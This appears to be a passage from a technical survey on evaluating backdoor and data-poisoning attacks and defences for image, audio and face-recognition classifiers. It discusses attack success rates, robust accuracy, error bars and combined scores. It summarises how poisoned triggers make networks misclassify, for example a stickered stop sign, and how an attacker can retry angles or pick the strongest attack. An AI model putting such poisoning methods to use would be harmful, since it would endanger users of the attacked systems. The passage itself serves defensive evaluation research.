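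| Attack | ASR (%) | Poisoned recordings |
|---|---|---|
| VSVC | 99.13 | 300 |
| PBSM | 97.13 | 350 |
| Ultrasonic | 95.40 | 400 |
| DABA | 94.26 | 450 |
| PIBA | 95.33 | 550 |

VSVC dominates the other four on these two measures. DABA and PIBA can't be ranked against each other, because PIBA has the higher ASR but needs more poison. Huang and colleagues' own single-trigger attack, with an ASR of 98.93% using 350 recordings, is also behind VSVC, although its ASR is lower by only three of the 1,500 test recordings.

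The number of poisoned samples at which an attack reaches its best ASR is an unstable measure, because the curve is nearly flat around its maximum. Chance results on a few test recordings could move the best point from 300 to 400 samples. The number needed to reach a fixed ASR, such as 90%, is easier to locate because it falls on the steep part of the curve. The table also omits clean accuracy, so an attack could rank first for needing few poisoned samples even if those samples greatly reduced clean accuracy.

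### What theory guarantees about the two error rates

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, prove limits on both error rates when the attacker adds triggers without changing labels. They write α for the poisoned share of the target class. Their first result holds with high probability for any network of a given size:

clean error ≤ (4 − 2α) / (1 − α) × training error + a term that shrinks as the training set grows

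The training error is the network's error rate on the poisoned training set. It is multiplied by a factor that is 4 when α is close to 0, 6 when half of the class is poisoned, and 22 when 90% is. The factor grows without limit as α approaches 1, where no clean examples of the target class remain for the proof to use. This agrees with the result from Turner and colleagues, who poisoned a whole class and found that the network misclassified every clean image in it.

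The other result limits the error on triggered inputs, meaning the share that the network does not assign to the target. That share covers inputs from every class, so it is 100% minus the ASR over all inputs. The main term is proportional to

(1 / α) × average training loss

Loss is a stricter measure than error, since it also penalises correct answers given with low confidence. The factor 1/α can be understood by imagining that all the remaining loss falls on the poisoned images. The fewer poisoned images there are, the higher the loss on each could be while the average stays low.

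This second limit needs extra conditions. Poisoned training images all come from the target class, so the network can fit them without learning to respond to the trigger on images from other classes. Yu and colleagues require a trigger that is similar for every image, that would mislead a network trained on clean data, and that works as a shortcut, meaning the network can learn it more easily than the image's real content.

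As α rises, the limit on clean error gets looser and the limit on triggered error gets tighter, which matches the usual direction of the measured curves. But these are upper limits, and the actual errors can be far below them. A factor that rises from 4 to 6 allows clean accuracy to fall but doesn't mean it will. In Turner's experiments, clean accuracy showed no apparent change with up to 25% of the class poisoned. So the theory can't predict where ASR will start to climb or how much poison a particular attack needs.

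## Error bars, and scoring a model after a defence

A measured ASR or clean accuracy can be off for two reasons. The test set holds a limited number of images, which causes sampling error. Repeating the same attack with another training run would also give somewhat different figures. A larger test set reduces the sampling error but not the variation between runs.

### Sampling error

If a network succeeds on a share p of n test images, then

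standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate that an unlimited supply of similar images would give. For an ASR of 90% on 9,000 images, it is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 9,000) = 0.0032, or 0.32 percentage points. For a clean accuracy of 94% on 10,000 images, it is 0.24 points. The true rate lies within two standard errors of the measured rate about 95% of the time, so an evaluator could report these results as 90% ± 0.6 and 94% ± 0.5 percentage points.

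Halving the standard error takes four times as many images, so figures for single classes are much less precise. A CIFAR-100 class has only 100 test images, and an accuracy of 70% on them has a standard error of 4.6 points. This affects the worst-class loss that Song and colleagues recommend, because the largest of 100 noisy losses is usually inflated by chance. If a repair changed whether the network is right on 10 images in each class, with gains and losses equally likely, the worst class would lose about 8 points by chance alone. The loss of 24 to 26 points that they found after one repair is far too large to be chance, but the 9-point loss they found after ordinary fine-tuning of a WaNet network may be mostly noise.

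The formula fails at 0% and 100%, where it gives an error of zero. If a test of n inputs produces no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Chen and colleagues tested one run of their attack keyed to a single photograph, using the photograph and 20 noisy copies, and all 21 succeeded. That result alone would allow a failure rate of up to 14%. They got 100% in all ten repetitions, which lowers the limit to about 1.4% if the repetitions were alike.

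### Comparing two networks on the same images

Suppose network A labels 9,400 of 10,000 images correctly and network B labels 9,350 correctly. If each network had its own random test set, the difference of 0.5 points would have a standard error of 0.34 points and could easily be chance. But evaluators normally use one test set for both, and two networks tend to fail on the same difficult images. Those images do not contribute to the difference. Only the images that exactly one network gets right matter, and when the two accuracies are close,

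standard error of the difference ≈ √(number of images that exactly one network gets right) / n

If A alone is right on 150 images and B alone on 100, the standard error is √250 / 10,000, or 0.16 points, and the 0.5-point gap is more than three standard errors. If the counts are 475 and 425, the standard error is 0.30 points and the same gap could be chance. Both cases produce the same two accuracies, so a reader can't tell them apart unless the paper also reports how often the networks disagree.

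The same method works for ASR when both networks get the same triggered images, as in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*. Evaluators can count the images that only the backdoored network classifies as the target class. This comparison shows whether these two networks differ, but not whether two attacks differ, because each attack might have produced a better or worse network on another run.

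### Variation between training runs

Researchers who repeat an attack usually vary the training seed, the choice of training images to poison, and the target class. The seed sets the network's initial weights and the order in which it sees the images. Repeating the training on one fixed poisoned dataset measures only the effect of the seed.

ASR often varies more between runs than clean accuracy does. Abad and colleagues ran each defence ten times against a *BadNets* attack that poisoned 0.5% of CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of them.

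ASR after a defence can vary widely between rounds. When Yu's defence, which detects unusual features and resets them, was tested against WaNet with class 1 as the target, the mean ASR over three rounds was 20.1%, with a standard deviation of 15.4 points. Clean accuracy varied by only 0.5 points. On 4,500 triggered images, sampling error would be about 0.6 points, so nearly all of the spread in ASR must come from differences between rounds. With only three rounds, a standard 95% interval for the mean runs from 0% to about 58%. The mean of 26.9% with class 3 as the target is therefore no evidence that class 3 is harder to defend.

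The results for class 0 suggest that the variation between rounds comes from the defence's detector rather than the reset. The detector caught 72.2% of the triggered images, with a standard deviation of 14.1 points, and the ASR was 27.7%, with a standard deviation of 14.2 points. That ASR is almost exactly the share of triggered images that the detector missed.

A mean can also describe a result that no run produced. Corallo and colleagues trained their digit-multiplying networks with five seeds for each target. For a patch trigger and an ordinary network, they report these ASRs, in per cent:

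| Target product | Mean ASR | Standard deviation | Runs that worked (inferred) | ASR in failed runs (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.1 | 39.5 | 4 of 5 | 1 |
| 13 | 59.9 | 48.9 | 3 of 5 | 0 |
| 24 | 80.7 | 38.3 | 4 of 5 | 4 |
| 81 | 80.1 | 39.5 | 4 of 5 | 1 |

The last two columns follow from the means and standard deviations. Rates between 0% and 100% that average 59.9% cannot have a standard deviation much above 49 points, and it gets that high only if every rate is close to 0% or 100%. Three runs must therefore have worked almost perfectly and two must have failed. The inferred rates in the failed runs match the share of digit pairs whose true product is the target, as the rates for the failed FTrojan attack did.

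An attacker who trains the network can discard failed runs and try again, but one who only supplies poisoned data has to accept whatever results from the victim's seed. For a target of 13, the attack would fail about two times in five. Clean accuracy couldn't be used to identify the failed runs, since it stayed above 98% with a standard deviation of at most 0.3 points. It varied far more in a clothing task, where the same researchers' FTrojan attack left one set of networks with a mean clean accuracy of 61.8% and a standard deviation of 36.1 points.

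The target class can matter more than the seed. Corallo and colleagues also tested DeepProbLog, a system in which a network reads the digit and a fixed program does the multiplication. The patch trigger had an ASR of 99.9% when the target was 0, 10% when it was 24, and 0% when it was 13. If the trigger makes the network read every digit as 0, every product is 0. If it makes the network read every digit as 8, the product is 24 only when the supplied number is 3, which is one case in ten. No two digits multiply to 13. An average over these targets would depend mainly on which ones the researchers included.

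The choice of poisoned images matters most when there are few of them. Wu and colleagues note that attack results often vary widely between repetitions because researchers pick these images at random. They compared random choice with three rules based on how confidently a clean network classifies each image. The rules made a clear difference when the attacker poisoned 1% of the training set, but most performed similarly at 10%.

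A reader also needs to know which runs a mean includes. Song and colleagues repaired each backdoored network three times, using different clean images, so their spread leaves out variation between backdoored networks. They also averaged only the repairs that brought ASR down to 10% or less. For one defence on a CIFAR-100 network with a WaNet backdoor, only one of the three repairs met this limit, so the reported ASR of 9.45% comes from that repair alone. Leaving out failed repairs suits their question, which is how much accuracy networks lose when a repair succeeds, but the figure would mislead someone who wanted to know how often the defence works.

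### Three outcomes for a triggered input

A defence succeeds if it leaves the network with a low ASR and a high clean accuracy. Clean accuracy matters here because a defence can lower the ASR by ruining the network. In tests by Abad and colleagues, networks treated with a defence called AIBD had an average ASR of 0.0% on CIFAR-100 at a poison rate of 0.5%, but were only 3.5% accurate on clean images. Their accuracy was about the same (3.6%) when the training data had not been poisoned, so the defence caused the damage. Abad and colleagues therefore recommend testing every defence on unpoisoned data.

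Even together, the two metrics leave out what happens to triggered inputs that no longer reach the target class. The network can assign a triggered image from another class to the target class, to its true class, or to some other wrong class. The shares of these three outcomes add up to 100%. The first is the ASR over non-target inputs, and the second is robust accuracy:

robust accuracy = (number of non-target inputs with f(T(x)) = y) / (number of non-target inputs)

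Suppose an evaluator tests a ten-class network on 9,000 triggered images before and after two different repairs:

| Network | Target class | True class | Another wrong class | ASR | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 8,900 | 80 | 20 | 98.9% | 0.9% |
| Repair A | 0 | 8,370 | 630 | 0% | 93% |
| Repair B | 0 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 0% | 50% |

Both repairs have an ASR of zero, and both could have a clean accuracy of 93%, because clean images carry no trigger. But the trigger still makes the network from repair B misclassify half of the images. If the network now classifies a stop sign with a sticker as a warning sign rather than a speed-limit sign, the attacker can no longer choose the label but can still make the car miss the stop sign.

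Liu and colleagues report a real case of this in their 2023 paper. Their defence, Non-Adversarial Backdoor (NAB), fights the attacker's backdoor with another one. It finds some suspicious training images, adds a small stamp to them and replaces their labels with its own guesses. At test time it stamps every input, so that the defender's backdoor overrides the attacker's. They compared it with Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), which retrains the network under the guidance of a cleaned copy, and with Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL). These are the results against the *BadNets* attack on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

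| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.99 | 100 | 0 (implied) |
| NAD | 89.09 | 2.04 | 87.66 |
| ABL | 91.85 | 0.26 | 91.69 |
| NAB | 93.26 | 0.93 | 72.10 |

NAB has the best clean accuracy and an ASR below 1%, but its robust accuracy is the lowest of the three defences. If ASR and robust accuracy cover the same images, the network assigned about 27% of triggered images to a wrong class other than the target. Liu and colleagues explain that the network learns the guessed labels, which are often wrong.

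Their remedy adds a fourth outcome, rejection. The system classifies each input with and without the stamp and gives no label if the two results differ. It rejected 98.61% of triggered images and 2.83% of clean ones. Liu and colleagues count a triggered image as handled if the system rejects it or labels it correctly, which it did for 99.14% of them. This is a good result where a person can deal with rejected inputs, but it is little evidence of whether the network can recognise the images.

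Wu and colleagues plot robust accuracy against ASR for many pairs of attack and defence. When the two add up to less than 100%, they treat the shortfall as a failure to recover the true label. It was smallest on CIFAR-10, then GTSRB, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and they conclude that recovery is harder when there are more classes. Ordinary errors explain part of this pattern, though. Their unpoisoned network was 93.65% accurate on CIFAR-10 but only 57.81% on Tiny ImageNet, so even a perfect repair would leave a shortfall of about 42 points there. The traffic signs of GTSRB are better evidence for their explanation, because the unpoisoned network was 98.11% accurate on them and the shortfall was still larger than on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is therefore easiest to judge when compared with an unpoisoned network's accuracy on the same triggered images.

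### Combining the metrics into one score

BackdoorBench also reports two combined scores, both of which run from 0 to 1. The defence effectiveness rate (DER) rewards a fall in ASR, and the robust improvement rate (RIR) rewards a rise in robust accuracy:

DER = (fall in ASR − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

RIR = (rise in robust accuracy − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

Each change is measured from the backdoored network, and a change in the opposite direction counts as zero. Applied to Liu's results, the two scores rank the defences differently:

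| Defence | DER | RIR |
|---|---|---|
| NAD | 0.965 | 0.914 |
| ABL | 0.988 | 0.948 |
| NAB | 0.992 | 0.857 |

NAB comes first on DER and last on RIR, because DER ignores where triggered images go once they leave the target class.

Both scores also give a point of clean accuracy the same weight as a point of ASR or robust accuracy. A defence that lowers ASR from 100% to 5% without reducing clean accuracy has the same DER, 0.975, as one that lowers ASR to 0% but loses 5 points of clean accuracy. Someone protecting a bank's model would weigh these two defences differently from someone protecting a photo album's.

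A defence can ruin a network and still get a fairly good DER. A defence that does nothing has a DER of 0.5. Suppose another defence makes a Tiny ImageNet network assign every image to the same non-target class, so that ASR falls from 100% to 0% and clean accuracy from 57.8% to 0.5%. Its DER is (1 − 0.573 + 1) / 2 = 0.71, slightly higher than the 0.70 of a defence that lowers ASR from 100% to 60% without reducing clean accuracy. Ruined networks score better on harder datasets because they had less accuracy to lose.

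Combined scores still appear in recent work. Yu used one to choose settings for projection, a type of defence that removes the trigger's main direction from the network's features:

J = ASR + fall in clean accuracy

A lower J is better. The best projection settings scored 0.908 against the blended trigger and 0.950 against SIG, a trigger made of faint stripes. Yu also tried replacing the features of every input with the same average, which lowered ASR to zero and clean accuracy from 95.4% to 9.8%. That gives a J of 0.856, which is better than projection's score on either trigger, even though the network now misclassifies most clean inputs.

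Yu used a different score to choose the settings for the final defence: ASR plus any shortfall in clean accuracy below 90% and in target-class accuracy below 85%. The wrecked network then scores about 1.65, much worse than an undefended network's 0.995. But this score ignores accuracy lost above the two thresholds, so a fall in clean accuracy from 95.4% to 90% adds nothing to it. Yu reports ASR and both accuracies separately in the results, so readers can apply their own thresholds.

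Song and colleagues select repaired networks by setting the 10% limit on ASR first and then taking the network with the highest clean accuracy, instead of using a combined score. The limit is also a judgement, but readers can see it and change it.

### When a low average is still dangerous

Chen and colleagues tested their attack on face recognition with real glasses. They photographed five people in a pair of reading glasses and in a pair of sunglasses, from five angles with each pair. To test one person, they poisoned the training set with 20 photographs of the other four people and up to 180 digitally edited faces, so the training set contained no images of the test person's face.

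With the reading glasses, after 80 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded on at least one of each person's five photographs, so everyone had at least one camera angle that worked. A 20% attack success rate would look weak in a table of results, but someone standing at a door can turn their head until the system accepts them. The wrong-key rate was again 0%.

Five photographs can show that the attack works from some angle, but they are too few to estimate anyone's success rate. One success in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

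A 20% attack success rate can describe very different attacks. If the sunglasses always worked for one person in five and never for the others, turning the head and trying again would not help anyone. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance, someone who tried five times would have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. Evaluators can distinguish these cases by reporting success for each person and the share of people who succeed within a fixed number of attempts. In the sunglasses results, two people reached 100% after 40 poisoned examples, while the other three were still below 100% after 200.

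Averaging over attacks has a similar problem, because an attacker can choose the one that works best. With Yu's defence, the average ASR over four triggers was 7.1%, but WaNet's was 27.7% and the other three were close to zero. Yu then tested an attacker who prepares for this kind of defence by training the network to keep triggered features close to the clean average. The defence still flagged 96.9% of triggered images, but resetting their features no longer changed the network's prediction, and the average ASR was 99.6%.
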